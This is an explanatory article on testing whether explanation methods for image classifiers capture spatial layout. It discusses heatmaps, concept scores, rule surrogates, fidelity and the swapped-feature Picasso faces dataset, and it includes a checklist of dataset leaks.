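# Choosing image datasets for testing explanations: classes that share parts but differ in layout

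## What explanations of image classifiers report, and why layout is hard to test

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label, such as "zebra", "teapot" or "tumour tissue". Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which are layers of simple numerical units whose settings a computer adjusts using thousands or millions of labelled examples. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (Wan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) writes the process as ŷ = g(f(x)), where an extractor f turns the image x into a list of numbers, called features, and a final stage g turns the features into the prediction ŷ. A person who reads the features learns almost nothing about why the network chose one label over another, which is what explanation methods try to show.

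The receptive field of a unit is the region of the input image that can influence it. In a convolutional network, a common design, first-layer units have receptive fields a few pixels wide, and receptive fields widen from layer to layer. Their size limits which units can respond to layout, meaning where the parts of an image (nameable pieces, such as an eye or a spout) lie relative to one another. A unit whose receptive field covers only one window of a house can respond to that window but not to where the next window lies, so a later stage has to combine information about the two.

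### Heatmaps, concept scores and rules

A heatmap scores each pixel or region of an image for its contribution to the prediction, and the scores are usually shown as colours over the picture. Some methods measure how strongly the output reacts to a small change in each pixel, some cover up regions and record how the output changes, and others pass the output backwards through the network and divide it among the pixels. Layer-wise relevance propagation is a method of the last kind, and its pixel scores add up to the classifier's output, as Finzel, Hilme and colleagues (2024) explain in *Telling More with Concepts and Relations*. A heatmap shows where the evidence lies in only one picture, so anyone who wants a conclusion about a whole class has to go through the pictures one at a time.

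A concept score measures how strongly a class prediction depends on a concept, a feature people can understand, such as stripes. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced a widely known version called TCAV. An analyst runs a few dozen pictures of striped things and a batch of random pictures through the network. A linear classifier learns to separate the two batches by the values they produce in one layer, and the direction at right angles to its boundary represents "striped". For each zebra photograph, the method then computes whether a small step in that direction would raise the zebra output. The score is the share of zebra photographs for which it would. Random pictures also yield a direction, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, and keep only concepts whose scores differ reliably from 0.5. *Naming the Concepts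 Classifiers Rely On* (2026) combines the two formats by pairing each named concept, such as "pointy ears", with its own heatmap.

A rule surrogate is a set of readable logical rules that a program learns to imitate a classifier's predictions. CoReX, a system by Finzel and colleagues, first locates concepts in each image. It then uses their positions to compute which spatial relations hold between pairs of them, such as "the nose is above the mouth". A rule learner then searches for rules that cover the images the classifier put in the target class and exclude the rest. One rule for telling teapots from vases is, in effect, that an image shows a teapot if it has a spout to the right of a handle. This rule covers only teapots that point to the right, so the surrogate needs other rules for the rest.

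The usual check on a surrogate is its fidelity, the share of images on which it gives the same answer as the classifier it explains:

fidelity = (images with the same answer) / (all images tested)

Fidelity doesn't depend on the true labels. If the classifier misclassifies a bulbous vase as a teapot, a surrogate with perfect fidelity does too. The formula also compares only answers, and two systems can agree on every answer for different reasons.

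### Towers and bungalows

Rabold, Schwalbe and Schmid (2021), in *Expressive Explanations of DNNs by Combining Concept Analysis with ILP*, illustrate what a heatmap leaves out with a tower, whose windows lie above one another, and a bungalow, whose windows lie side by side. An explanation that highlights all the windows may be correct for both buildings without showing what separates them. Among other gaps, the paper notes that a bright patch over an eye does not reveal that the tightened lids mattered, and that no highlight can express that a person is *not* holding a weapon. In the paper's logical notation, visual methods can state only that the image contains a part and that the part is at a certain position, so they cannot express "above", which needs two parts in one statement.

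When a heatmap highlights a tower's stacked windows, viewers see the stacking in the photograph, but the heatmap doesn't show whether the classifier used it. Suppose a tower has two windows, and a heatmap method divides a classifier's output evenly among the parts that produced it. One classifier outputs 1 if the two windows are stacked and 0 if they are not. Another adds 0.5 for every window, wherever it is. Both output 1 for the tower, so each window gets 0.5 and the heatmaps are identical, even though only the first classifier can tell the tower from a bungalow with two windows side by side.

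Tomaszewska and Biecek (2024), in *Position*, make the same point with two images of the same two triangles, set at different angles to each other. A heatmap highlights two triangles in both images. Translating the highlights into concepts does not help, because the list for each image is still "two triangles". They compare the missing information to an interaction term in statistics, which represents an effect that two variables have only in combination. They also tried five common heatmap methods on networks trained to estimate the distance to the nearest vehicle in road photographs. One method highlighted the nearest vehicle, but the same highlight could equally explain why a network would label the picture a car rather than a plane.

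### Why most test images hide the weakness

Suppose a classifier must tell zebras from plain brown horses. A heatmap highlights the stripes, the concept score for "striped" is high, and a rule surrogate uses one condition, that the image contains stripes. All three explanations may well be complete for this task. But the task doesn't show how any of them would perform if the answer depended on where the stripes were.

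Standard photograph collections are closer to the zebra case than one might expect. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built a network that cannot use layout beyond the borders of a small patch. It scores each patch separately for every class and averages the scores, so the positions of the patches don't affect the result. Such a network would score five loose wheels higher for "bike" than a photograph of a bicycle. They tested it on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in a thousand classes. With patches of 33 by 33 pixels, in images 224 pixels wide, the network had the right label among its top five guesses for 87.6% of the test pictures. Brendel and Bethge concluded that for ImageNet "local image features are enough".

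That result shows what a network can do without layout, which is not quite the same as what ordinary networks do. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, tested the ordinary ones. They cut photographs into a grid of three by three pieces, shuffled the pieces and measured how much accuracy survived. Twelve networks kept between 80% and 96% of their original accuracy, and human viewers kept about 97%. With a grid of six by six the networks kept only 22% to 76%. It would be a mistake to read the finer grid as a pure measure of layout, because pieces about 37 pixels wide slice through the parts themselves. The coarse grid is more telling. Its pieces, about 75 pixels wide, can hold a whole eye or a whole wheel, and scattering them did modest harm. (The photographs were mostly ones that a standard network had classified with great confidence,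 so harder pictures might suffer more.)

A good result on ImageNet is therefore weak evidence that an explanation method captures layout. *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* covers 500 ImageNet classes, far more than earlier work of its kind, and a test on that scale can show a lot about how well a method names and locates parts. But a method that cannot express "above" would do almost as well on ImageNet as one that can.

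### Three questions that often run together

Whether a classifier uses layout is a fact about the network, independent of any explanation of it. Vision researchers use the term "configural processing" when the precise arrangement of parts matters (*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, 2025). Some networks do poorly at it. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) reports a test of CLIP, a network that matches pictures with captions. Given a correct caption and a version with the spatial relation altered, CLIP placed the picture closer to the correct one only 34.0% of the time, where guessing would give about half. One interpretation in the paper is that the image half of CLIP captures which objects occur together more than how they are arranged. The evidence for this is weaker than the percentage suggests, because the average difference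 in similarity was tiny and the text half of the network may have contributed to the errors.

Some explanation formats can express layout better than others. A heatmap has a score for each place but none for pairs of places. *CREG* (2026), which concerns models that answer questions about pictures, warns that a plausible heatmap may fail to expose a relation even when the model has answered correctly. A rule surrogate can express layout if its vocabulary includes words such as "above". It is less clear whether concept scores can. They usually cover parts, colours and textures, but in TCAV the concept is whatever the analyst's example pictures have in common. In principle, someone could collect pictures of stacked things and compute a score for "stacked", but they would still need to show that the resulting direction represented stacking and not, say, tall objects.

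An explanation can use a format that expresses layout and still misreport what the classifier did. Suppose every tower in a test set is grey and every bungalow is red brick. A classifier might go entirely by colour, while a surrogate with the rule "one window is above another" agrees with it on every image. Fidelity is then 100%, but the explanation is wrong. Wan and colleagues caution more generally that methods that explain a finished classifier derive their explanations separately from the prediction process, and the two may not match.

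Explanations built into the classifier can go wrong too. *Keeping Parts Honest* (Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams, 2026) examines vision transformers, networks in which every patch of the image exchanges information with every other patch. Some of these classifiers present their decision as a sum of evidence from separate parts. When the researchers painted over a part with the mean colour, existing models still assigned it 75% to 95% of its original evidence, which must have come from elsewhere in the image. A score labelled "beak" may therefore contain information about the wing, and possibly about where the wing is. In the paper's own design, which computes one score from each part alone and another from each pair of parts, a painted-over part kept only 3%. The pair scores still don't describe layout, because the design re-centres every part before encoding it, so they seem to receive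 no direct information about the distance or direction between the two parts.

Two networks can disagree about an image even when their explanations are the same. In a thought experiment that Tomaszewska and Biecek discuss, a face has its features in the wrong places. A convolutional network would probably still label it a face, while a capsule network, which is designed to track how parts fit together, would not. Heatmaps for both would probably highlight the same eyes, nose and mouth. The point about heatmaps holds even though convolutional networks can learn to tell such faces from normal ones, as Rabold and colleagues showed by training several to do so almost perfectly.

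### Classes that share concepts but not relations

A useful test of layout needs classes that nobody could separate using only a list of their parts. Finzel and colleagues therefore looked for datasets with classes "very likely to share concepts" but without the same spatial relations between those concepts. Towers and bungalows meet this criterion, at least if both have the same kinds of windows and doors, but zebras and brown horses do not. The criterion is loose because it relies on a judgement about what the classes contain and does not require counting the parts in the images. Such datasets have been scarce. In 2024, Tomaszewska and Biecek knew of no benchmark that tested whether purely visual models use spatial context, and Finzel and colleagues end their paper by asking for more datasets in which relations determine the class.

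Developers who want to claim that their explanation method reports relations need these tests, as do people who check classifiers before others rely on them. Tomaszewska and Biecek mention surveillance software, for which a person with a knife may be heading towards someone or away from them. Their medical example is probably more pressing. Doctors need to know whether lesions are clustered or widespread, because that bears on the stage of the disease and the choice of treatment. Both kinds of image contain lesions, and a heatmap that accurately marks every lesion does not show whether their spread affected the classifier's output.

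A medical classifier may also rely on features that have little to do with lesions or their spread. Burgert and colleagues trained the same type of network on five collections of medical images, and for most of them accuracy fell substantially when they removed the colour. The exception was a set of chest X-rays, which were already greyscale. If colour separates the classes, an explanation that cites well-placed lesions could satisfy a doctor but misdescribe the classifier.

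## Stating the condition: equal parts in both classes, with layout deciding the class

Finzel and colleagues' criterion is that classes should share concepts but differ in spatial relations, and it can be made precise enough to check. Tomaszewska and Biecek describe an unusually clear case, a square table with all four legs attached to the same side. It has the same top and legs as a normal table, but it would collapse. A dataset with normal tables in one class and collapsing tables in the other would test layout well, and two equations show why.

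### The condition

Let Y be the class of an image, P the collection of its parts and L their layout. P ignores order but counts repeats, so a face with two eyes has a different P from a face with one. The condition is:

I(P; Y) = 0

H(Y | P, L) = 0

I(P; Y) is the mutual information between parts and class. It measures, in bits, how much knowing the parts reduces uncertainty about the class, and it is zero exactly when every collection of parts is equally frequent in both classes. H(Y | P, L) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows both the parts and the layout. A standard identity links the two:

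I(P, L; Y) = I(P; Y) + I(L; Y | P)

When two classes are equally common, knowing an image's class gives one bit of information. The parts provide that whole bit for zebras and brown horses, because only zebras have stripes, while the layout provides it for the two kinds of table. In *Spatial Blindness in Whole-Slide Multiple Instance Learning*, Li and Su (2026) make the same distinction for microscope slides of tissue, calling the two sources "composition" and "topology".

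The condition allows images to differ in which parts they have. For example, some faces may wear glasses, as long as glasses are equally common in both classes. The safest way to build the dataset is to give every image a partner in the other class with exactly the same parts.

Whether a dataset meets the condition depends on its labels as well as its images. Ricci, Kim and Serre (2018), in *Same-different problems strain convolutional neural networks*, placed small black-and-white patterns on a blank background and labelled the same images in two ways. The first labelling recorded whether the patterns were side by side or one above the other. As long as the patterns and their positions vary independently, a list of the patterns doesn't help predict this label, so the condition holds. The second labelling recorded whether any two patterns were identical. A list of the patterns is enough to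 determine this label, so the condition fails.

### The parts-only baseline

The parts-only baseline is the best accuracy anyone could reach from knowing which parts are present and nothing about where they are. The best strategy is to pick the more common class for each collection of parts p, which gives:

baseline = Σₚ Pr(P = p) × max_y Pr(Y = y | P = p)

If P carries no information about Y, knowing the parts doesn't change the probability of each class. The formula then reduces to the share of the larger class, which is 50% for two balanced classes. But if 90% of the images show normal tables, always answering "normal" is right 90% of the time, even though the parts carry no information about the class.

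Small differences in the parts raise the baseline quickly. Suppose 70% of towers have six windows and 30% have four, and the shares are reversed for bungalows. Someone who only counts windows classifies 70% of the buildings correctly. A rule surrogate that only counts windows would also have 70% fidelity to a perfect classifier, so 70% fidelity would not be evidence that a surrogate had captured layout.

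Li and Su built two datasets that illustrate both halves of the condition. Each example is a bag of handwritten digits with coordinates. In the first dataset, the class depends on whether a 9 is present. In the second, every bag contains the same digits, and the class depends on whether five key digits lie close together. They report AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random member of the target class above a random non-member, so guessing gives 0.5. A classifier that ignores coordinates reached 0.998 on the first dataset and 0.505 on the second. Their method, which uses coordinates, reached 0.987 on the second, so the classes can be told apart by layout. A third classifier could also use coordinates but reached only 0.532, so a poor score on such a dataset doesn't show that the dataset is faulty.

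### Twelve faces

The percentages that follow come from counting the ways to arrange the features of a face, not from a published experiment. Take a face with four fixed slots: two level eye slots at the top, a nose slot below and midway between them, and a mouth slot below the nose slot. If the two eyes are interchangeable, as in the swapped-face images of Rabold and colleagues, there are 4!/2! = 12 distinct arrangements, of which 1 is right and 11 are wrong. Assume that half the images show the right arrangement and the other half are drawn uniformly from the 11 wrong ones.

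Balanced accuracy is the average of two shares: the right faces that a rule accepts and the wrong faces that it rejects.

| Rule for accepting a face | Wrong arrangements accepted | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Two eyes, a nose and a mouth are present | 11 of 11 | 50% |
| The mouth is in the mouth slot | 2 of 11 | 10/11, about 91% |
| The nose is higher than the mouth | 4 of 11 | 9/11, about 82% |
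| The nose is higher than the mouth, and something is higher than the nose | 0 of 11 | 100% |

With the mouth in its own slot, the nose can go in any of the other three, which gives the right face and two wrong ones. The rule therefore rejects 9 of the 11 wrong arrangements, and its balanced accuracy is (1 + 9/11)/2 = 10/11. Four wrong arrangements satisfy "nose higher than mouth". They have the nose in one of the two eye slots and the mouth in the nose or mouth slot. In all four, the nose is in the top row, so nothing is higher than it, and the extra requirement in the last rule rejects them.

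The condition holds exactly in this dataset, yet a classifier that checks one place in the frame does better than one that compares the nose with the mouth. Some relations would do better still, such as "the two eyes are level", which scores 21/22, or about 95%. But checking two absolute positions, the mouth in the mouth slot and the nose in the nose slot, scores 100%, so a classifier could solve the whole task without comparing any two parts. A surrogate with the last rule in the table would match that classifier's output on every image, but its explanation would be wrong.

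These figures depend on how the wrong faces are made. If every wrong face came from swapping only two unlike parts, there would be five wrong arrangements, and "mouth in the mouth slot" and "nose higher than the mouth" would both score 80%.

### Moving the whole face

Networks rely on absolute position when it reveals the class. Kayhan and van Gemert (2020), in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, trained small convolutional networks on black images with one red and one green block. In one class red was to the left of green, and in the other it was to the right. They also put the pair near the top of the image in one class and near the bottom in the other. One network scored 100% on new images with the same bias. When they swapped the heights and kept the left-right order, it scored 0.2%, because it had learned to classify the images by height instead of left-right order.

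A convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere in the image, but near the border a filter runs out of pixels, so its response there differs from its response elsewhere. Over many layers, this difference spreads inwards. In another of their experiments, a standard network could still tell a picture in the top left from one in the bottom right after they added 128 black pixels on every side. An ordinary input image is 224 pixels wide, so no pixel is more than 112 from the border. Centring the faces well away from the edge therefore doesn't stop the network from detecting position.

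What does help is to make position uninformative by shifting the whole face at random, with the same range of shifts for both classes. Suppose the eyes, nose and mouth lie one row apart, and the face moves down by 0 to K − 1 rows, each equally likely. Before the shift, the mouth is in the third row of every right face. Among the 11 wrong arrangements it is in the top row in 6, the second row in 3 and the third row in 2. Adding the shift to both and comparing them row by row gives the best balanced accuracy from the mouth's row alone, for K of at least 2:

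½ + 15/(22K)

With two possible heights this is 84%, with ten 57%, and with fifty 51%. The excess over 50% comes from the ends of the range, since a mouth in the very top row can only belong to a wrong face. "Nose higher than the mouth" still scores 82%, because the shift moves both parts by the same amount.

The face also has to move sideways, because in 6 of the 11 wrong arrangements the mouth is in an eye slot, off the midline. With vertical shifts alone, the rule "the mouth is on the midline" would score 77%. If the outline of the head moves with the features, the rule "the mouth is just above the chin" still scores 91%. A test of layout can allow this second rule because it relates the mouth to the head, but an explanation method would need a word for "chin" to report it.

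Some recent datasets have the same leak. In *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026), one shape always sits at the centre of a three-by-three grid, and the task is to name a second shape's relation to it. A second shape in the top cell is always "above", so a network could answer every question without using the central shape. The fixed grid suits that paper, which compares paired images that differ in one controlled respect. A test of whether a classifier uses relations would need to move the pair around a larger frame.

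*Explaining Explainability* (2024) includes classes that differ only in absolute position, such as whether a blue triangle is in the top or bottom half of the image. These classes have equal parts and can show whether an explanation reflects position, but they involve no relation between parts.

### Position, relation and template

A classifier could solve the face task in a third way, by comparing the image with one large template of a whole face. Psychologists have long argued over whether people do something similar. Piepers and Robbins (2012), in *A Review and Clarification of the Terms “holistic,” “configural,” and “relational”*, distinguish first-order relations, such as eyes above nose and nose above mouth, from second-order relations, the exact spacing of the features. They doubt the purely holistic view, in which people match faces against templates that do not break down into parts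 or relations. One reason is that each change of viewpoint, expression or hairstyle would need another template.

Shifting the face distinguishes the absolute-position strategy from relations and templates. It can't distinguish relations from templates, because a network can slide a template across the image. On the twelve faces, a sliding template of the right face and the two-relation rule always give the same answer, so no set of labels for those images could distinguish them.

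New images can help show whether a classifier relies on first-order relations between parts or on a rigid template. If the nose moves down a little but stays above the mouth, every first-order relation stays the same, but the image matches a rigid template less well. *MindSet* (2024), a collection of psychological tests for neural networks, describes experiments of this kind with artificial shapes. People were much more likely to mistake a changed shape for the original when a part had moved but the relations were intact than when a relation had changed. Two standard convolutional networks treated both kinds of changed shape as equally similar to the original, which is closer to what we would expect from template matching.

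Another option is to test relations between objects the network has never seen together. Yamamoto, Noguchi and Tanizawa (2026), in *Left-Right Symmetry Breaking in CLIP-style Vision-Language Models*, reduced images to a row of ten pixels, with each object a single numbered pixel. In one setting, they trained networks on pairs drawn from 15 kinds of object and showed them 5 other kinds only singly. They then tested whether the networks could match captions to pairs drawn from those 5 kinds. With enough kinds of object in training, accuracy on the new pairs was high, which a separate template for each pair of objects could not have produced.

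Yamamoto and colleagues then examined a simplified version of the network and found that it derived the relation from absolute positions. Part of the network gave steadily more weight to objects further to the right, whatever they were, which let it pick out the right-hand object of any pair. When they removed the contribution of position, left-right accuracy fell to about 50%. The network therefore answered as a classifier that uses relations would, even though it worked from absolute positions. Behaviour on a dataset can rule out a classifier that uses *only* the absolute position of one part, but it doesn't show how a network computes a relation.

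A large enough stock of templates can also imitate a relation. Ricci and colleagues suspected that networks trained to judge whether two patterns were identical stored one template for each relative arrangement of the patterns. This becomes harder in larger images because more arrangements are possible. In images more than 60 pixels wide, over half of the training runs never rose above chance. But the same network learned the side-by-side task quickly at every image size, so the evidence for templates concerns sameness and may not apply to layout. A dataset with shifts, varied spacing and new combinations of parts can show that a classifier answers as if it used the relation. Researchers have to examine the network itself to tell whether it uses the relation or a large family of templates.

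### How large is a part?

A network need not divide a face into eyes, nose and mouth, as the examples so far have done. Farahat, Effenberger and Vinck (2022), in *A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks*, built networks with receptive fields of 11, 23, 47, 95 and 227 pixels, and treated each network's features as object parts at that scale. A dataset's parts-only baseline likewise depends on patch size, and can be 50% at one size and 100% at another.

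Cutting each of the twelve faces into patches the size of one slot yields two eyes, a nose and a mouth in both classes. Taller patches can cover the nose slot and the mouth slot together, and only the right arrangement has a nose directly above a mouth. A classifier that lists these taller patches and ignores their positions therefore scores 100%. Whether it "uses layout" depends on the scale, because it uses the layout within each patch but not how the patches are arranged.

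Two classes with equal numbers of eyes and mouths can also differ in much smaller patches, where parts meet. In a normal face, the strip beside the bridge of the nose contains the edge of an eye, but when a mouth is in the eye slot, the same strip contains the corner of a lip. A network with a receptive field of a few dozen pixels might be able to tell the classes apart from these patches alone.

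*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* controls the scale more tightly. An image generator produced sets of sixteen square patches that depict, for example, a wolf in one order and an elephant in another. A classifier that receives only the unordered squares has to give both pictures the same label, so it can never get both right. Patches that straddle two squares do differ between the pictures, so the researchers tested whether these could help BagNets, the patch-averaging networks of Brendel and Bethge, whose receptive fields cross the seams. The BagNets scored close to chance. This is good evidence that the seams don't help a network trained on ordinary photographs, though one trained on the anagrams might learn to use them.

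Cutting and shuffling finished photographs is riskier. Farahat and colleagues warn that it damages the parts as well as their arrangement and leaves high-contrast edges, so they shuffled features inside the network instead. If only one class has been cut and shuffled, a model can identify that class by those edges.

### A checklist of leaks

A leak is any unintended difference between the classes that lets a classifier succeed without using layout. Some leaks come from moving the parts. A mouth is wider than an eye, so a designer who shrinks it to fit an eye slot creates small mouths that occur only in wrong faces. *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?* (2026) reports that an object's size and position both affect whether models that match pictures with captions detect it, so a part could also go undetected more often in one class than in the other. Other leaks are unrelated to the parts. Finzel and colleagues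 mention the known case of a classifier that recognised horses by a copyright notice.

| Property | How it can reveal the class | How to equalise it |
|---|---|---|
| Part identity | One class has open mouths and the other closed ones | Draw the parts for both classes from one pool |
| Count | Overlapping parts hide an eye more often in one class | Count the visible parts in every image |
| Size | Parts shrink or stretch to fit the wrong slot | Use slots that fit every part at its normal size |
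| Colour | Skin around a moved part doesn't match its new surroundings | Match skin tones, or test again in greyscale |
| Absolute position | A part has a fixed place in the frame in one class | Shift the whole object at random, in both directions |
| Borders | Cut edges surround the parts in one class only | Cut out and paste the parts in both classes |
| Background | Each class has its own scenery, lighting or captions | Use every background equally often in both classes |

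Most rows can be checked by measuring the property in every image, for instance the average colour or the width of the mouth, and training a small classifier on that measurement alone. With balanced classes, it should score about 50%. On 1,000 test images, a score based on chance will usually fall between 47% and 53%, so 60% would mean a leak. It also helps to test the measurements together. If one class had wide red mouths and narrow pale ones, and the other had wide pale mouths and narrow red ones, neither width nor colour alone would predict the class, but the two together would identify it every time.

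## Swapped facial features: how the Picasso dataset was made and what it showed

Picasso is a dataset of normal and mixed-up faces. The twelve-face calculation describes an idealised version of it. Rabold and colleagues built the dataset to test a method that explains a network with logical rules. They needed classes that differ in their spatial relations, and with faces, anyone can check whether a rule makes sense. Rabold's doctoral dissertation, *Relational Explanations for Visual Domains* (2024), gives the fullest account of how they made the images.

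### Cutting out and pasting back

The faces in Picasso come from the frontal portraits in FASSEG, a collection with a label for every pixel of an eye, nose or mouth. FASSEG has 70 frontal faces and 200 faces in various poses, according to *Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022), a review of methods for finding concepts inside networks.

For each portrait, the researchers put a box around each labelled feature and recorded the centres of the boxes as four slots. They cut out the eyes, nose and mouth and added them to a common pool. Then they painted over the gaps by hand with patches of skin, which left a blank face with the original hair, outline and background. To make a new image, they pasted two eyes, a nose and a mouth from the pool onto the four slots of a blank face. A normal face has every feature in a slot of its own kind, while a mixed-up face has some in the wrong kind of slot, such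 as an eye where the nose belongs. Left and right eyes count as the same kind, so swapping only the eyes doesn't make a face mixed-up.

The faces in both classes have features pasted in from the same pool. If the normal faces had been untouched portraits, a classifier could have recognised every mixed-up face by its pasted edges. If the features were drawn at random, open mouths or dark eyes should also be about equally common in both classes. Every image has two eyes, a nose and a mouth, so a classifier can't tell the classes apart by counting parts either.

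The most serious leak that remains is absolute position. The features go only into the original slots and nothing shifts the face within the frame, so on any one blank face the mouth slot always covers the same pixels. The shortcuts from the twelve-face calculation are therefore available here too. Rabold and colleagues don't report how often each wrong arrangement occurs, so the 91% for checking the mouth slot alone may not apply exactly.

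Feature size may also give away the class. A full-sized mouth in an eye slot could overlap its neighbours, and neither account mentions resizing or overlaps. The painted skin could give it away too. The 2021 study describes a skin-like texture over the whole facial area, while the dissertation describes patches over the features. If the paint covers only the old features, an eye in the mouth slot leaves paint showing on both sides, but a mouth there hides most of it. Visible paint would then be more common in mixed-up faces. A small classifier trained only on measurements of overlap and visible paint could test whether they reveal the class, but neither account reports one.

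The stock of faces is also small. Picasso has 20,000 images, so if they use all 70 frontal portraits, each nose, mouth and blank face appears in about 286 of them on average. Unless the researchers reserved some people's faces and features for testing, which neither account mentions, the test images are new combinations of pieces that also appear in the training images. In that case, high test accuracy is weak evidence of how well a network would do with a new person's face.

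### Three networks and three rules

The first study on the Picasso dataset appeared at a German AI conference in 2020 and online in 2021. Its networks are now mainly of historical interest, since AlexNet, VGG16 and ResNeXt-50 are all convolutional designs from the 2010s. Rabold and colleagues started with versions pretrained on ImageNet and retrained the last few layers of each with a single pass through 18,002 Picasso images. On 1,998 test images, half of them normal, all three networks were more than 99% accurate. Knowing only which parts were present would give 50% accuracy, so the networks must have used some information about where the parts were, which could be absolute position, layout or both.

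To explain the networks, the researchers first trained detectors for eyes, noses and mouths. A detector is a small linear model that slides over the output of one layer and marks where it finds, say, a nose, producing a rough mask of that part. The researchers trained the detectors on 452 of the 500 labelled images they had for each concept. Separate training runs gave different detectors, so they averaged 15 for each concept and layer, then chose the best layer. The overlap between the masks and the target regions was only 30% to 35% of their combined area for VGG16, and 23% to 27% for AlexNet. Masks this imprecise can still show that a nose is above a mouth.

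The next step reduces each mask to a position. The method keeps the largest connected patch, or the two largest for eyes, and takes the middle of the box around it. It then compares positions in pairs. One part is "above" another if it is higher in the image and the horizontal distance between them is at most about twice the vertical distance. "Left of" works the same way, with horizontal and vertical swapped. A part diagonal to another can therefore be both above it and to its left.

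Inductive logic programming turns these facts into rules. Stephen Muggleton introduced this kind of machine learning in 1991. It starts from a list of facts B, a set of positive examples E⁺ and a set of negative examples E⁻, and looks for a set of rules H such that:

B and H together imply every example in E⁺

B and H together imply no example in E⁻

Here E⁺ contains images that the network labelled as normal faces, correctly or not, and E⁻ contains the others. The facts are statements such as "image 7 contains part a", "a is a nose" and "a is above b".

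Rabold and colleagues used a program called Aleph, which picks one positive image and writes a rule with every part and relation in that image as a condition. It then searches for a shorter rule, made from some of those conditions, that covers many positive images and few negative ones. For example, if the first rule for a face includes "the left eye is left of the nose", "the nose is above the mouth" and a dozen other conditions, Aleph can drop any that don't help to exclude mixed-up faces. Once it has found a shorter rule, it sets aside the images that the rule covers and starts again with one of the rest.

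The researchers gave Aleph 100 of the 1,998 test images, 50 from each predicted class. They chose the images with outputs closest to 0.5, the boundary between the classes, because these should best show where the boundary lies. But some of the chosen images had outputs of 0 or 1, so the networks must have given few faces outputs in between.

The single rule Aleph found for VGG16 is that an image is a face if it contains a nose and a mouth, the nose is above the mouth, and some other part is above the nose. That part has to be an eye, since eyes are the only other parts. All the images contain a nose and a mouth, so the rule separates faces from non-faces only by the two spatial relations.

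| Network | Conditions, besides containing a nose and a mouth | Fidelity | Disagreements in 1,998 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | The nose is above the mouth, and another part is above the nose | 99.60% | 8 |
| AlexNet | Another part is above the nose, above the mouth and left of the nose | 99.05% | 19 |
| ResNeXt-50 | Same as for VGG16 | 99.75% | 5 |

The AlexNet rule doesn't require the nose to be above the mouth. Suppose the nose and mouth of a normal face change places. The left eye is still above both of them and, in ordinary English, still to the left of the nose. The rule can reject this face only because of the special definition of "left of", so someone who read the rule without the definition would misunderstand it. When the nose is in the mouth's place, its vertical distance from the eye may be more than twice the horizontal distance, and then "left of" no longer applies.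 Rabold writes that all three rules correctly describe a normal face by construction, but for AlexNet this depends on the proportions of the face.

### What 99% fidelity can show

The fidelity test included the 100 images Aleph had learned from, but this makes little difference. Even if the rules matched the networks on all 100, fidelity on the other 1,898 images would still be 99.58%, 99.00% and 99.74%.

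The result does show that the rules express something about position. A rule that only lists parts can't beat 50% accuracy on Picasso if the detectors find the parts equally well in both classes. If the nose detector had often missed noses in eye slots, "contains a nose" alone could have separated many of the images, but then Aleph would probably have found a shorter rule. The study met its main aim because the VGG16 rule can't be expressed as a heatmap.

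High fidelity is much weaker evidence about how the networks work. If a network is right on a share *a* of the images and a rule is right on a share *r*, the two must agree on a share of at least *a* + *r* − 1. When both are 99% accurate, their fidelity, the share of images on which they agree, is at least 98%, however different their methods are. So any rule that sorts Picasso correctly will have high fidelity to any network that does the same, including a network that only checks the mouth and nose slots.

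### CoReX: filters in place of named parts

Several of the same researchers later developed CoReX, which doesn't need anyone to label eyes or noses beforehand. Finzel, Hilme, Rabold and colleagues (2024) first released the CoReX paper as *When a Relation Tells More Than a Concept* and later retitled it *Telling More with Concepts and Relations*. The University of Bamberg lists the first version as a preprint, and Rabold's dissertation lists the paper as submitted to the journal *Machine Learning*.

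The Picasso experiment again used a VGG16 network pretrained on ImageNet, but this time retrained only its final, fully connected layers and left the convolutional filters unchanged. CoReX treats each of the 512 filters in the last convolutional layer as a possible concept. It uses concept relevance propagation, a variant of layer-wise relevance propagation that can trace the share of the output passing through a single filter. Each filter gets its own heatmap and a relevance score, which is positive if the filter contributed to the target class and negative if it counted against it.

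CoReX discards the filters with low relevance and outlines the relevant region of each remaining one. It uses many more relations between the outlines than the first study did, including eight compass directions, overlap, containment and closeness. Aleph learns rules from the resulting facts, as before.

Finzel and colleagues ran this procedure on 500 training images and again on 500 test images, learning a separate set of rules from each sample. Fidelity was 0.986 for the training images (7 disagreements) and 0.998 for the test images (1 disagreement). These figures are consistent with scoring each set of rules on the same 500 images it was learned from, so the second figure doesn't seem to measure performance on unseen images.

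The rules and the network disagreed on seven images. The network also made seven mistakes in the training sample, each time accepting a mixed-up face as normal. If these are the same seven images, the rules matched the true labels where the network did not, and would therefore describe the dataset better than they describe the network.

The rules are also much more fragmented than the single rule of the first study. The broadest rule for the training images, which requires filter 357 to be above filter 407, covers only 44 of the 257 images that the network accepted. The best rule for the test images covers 62 of 250. The training rules use 44 different filters and the test rules use 31. The published rules identify filters by number, so a reader would have to work out what filter 357 responds to before the rule could tell them anything about noses and mouths.

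Many narrow rules can together fit a sample closely without describing anything general. Finzel and colleagues tried a second rule learner, Popper, with a limit of 30 minutes per run. Fidelity on Picasso fell to between 0.846 and 0.890, although the network was the same. In one of these runs, the rules used only three filters and still matched the network's answers on 87% of the training images. A few filters seem to account for most of the network's answers, with Aleph's many narrow rules seeming to cover the rest.

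### A comparison that nobody ran

Running the same rule learner without relations and measuring how far fidelity falls would show whether relations matter to the rules. Neither study includes this comparison, and neither do CoReX's appendices or Rabold's dissertation. The appendices compare two settings for Popper, but these differ only in whether the search starts from concepts or from relations.

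The gap isn't serious for the first study, because we can predict the result. *Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models* (2026) describes a method whose rules use only the presence or absence of each concept from an expert's list and ignore relations between concepts. If the list were "eye, nose, mouth", these rules would give the same answer for every Picasso image.

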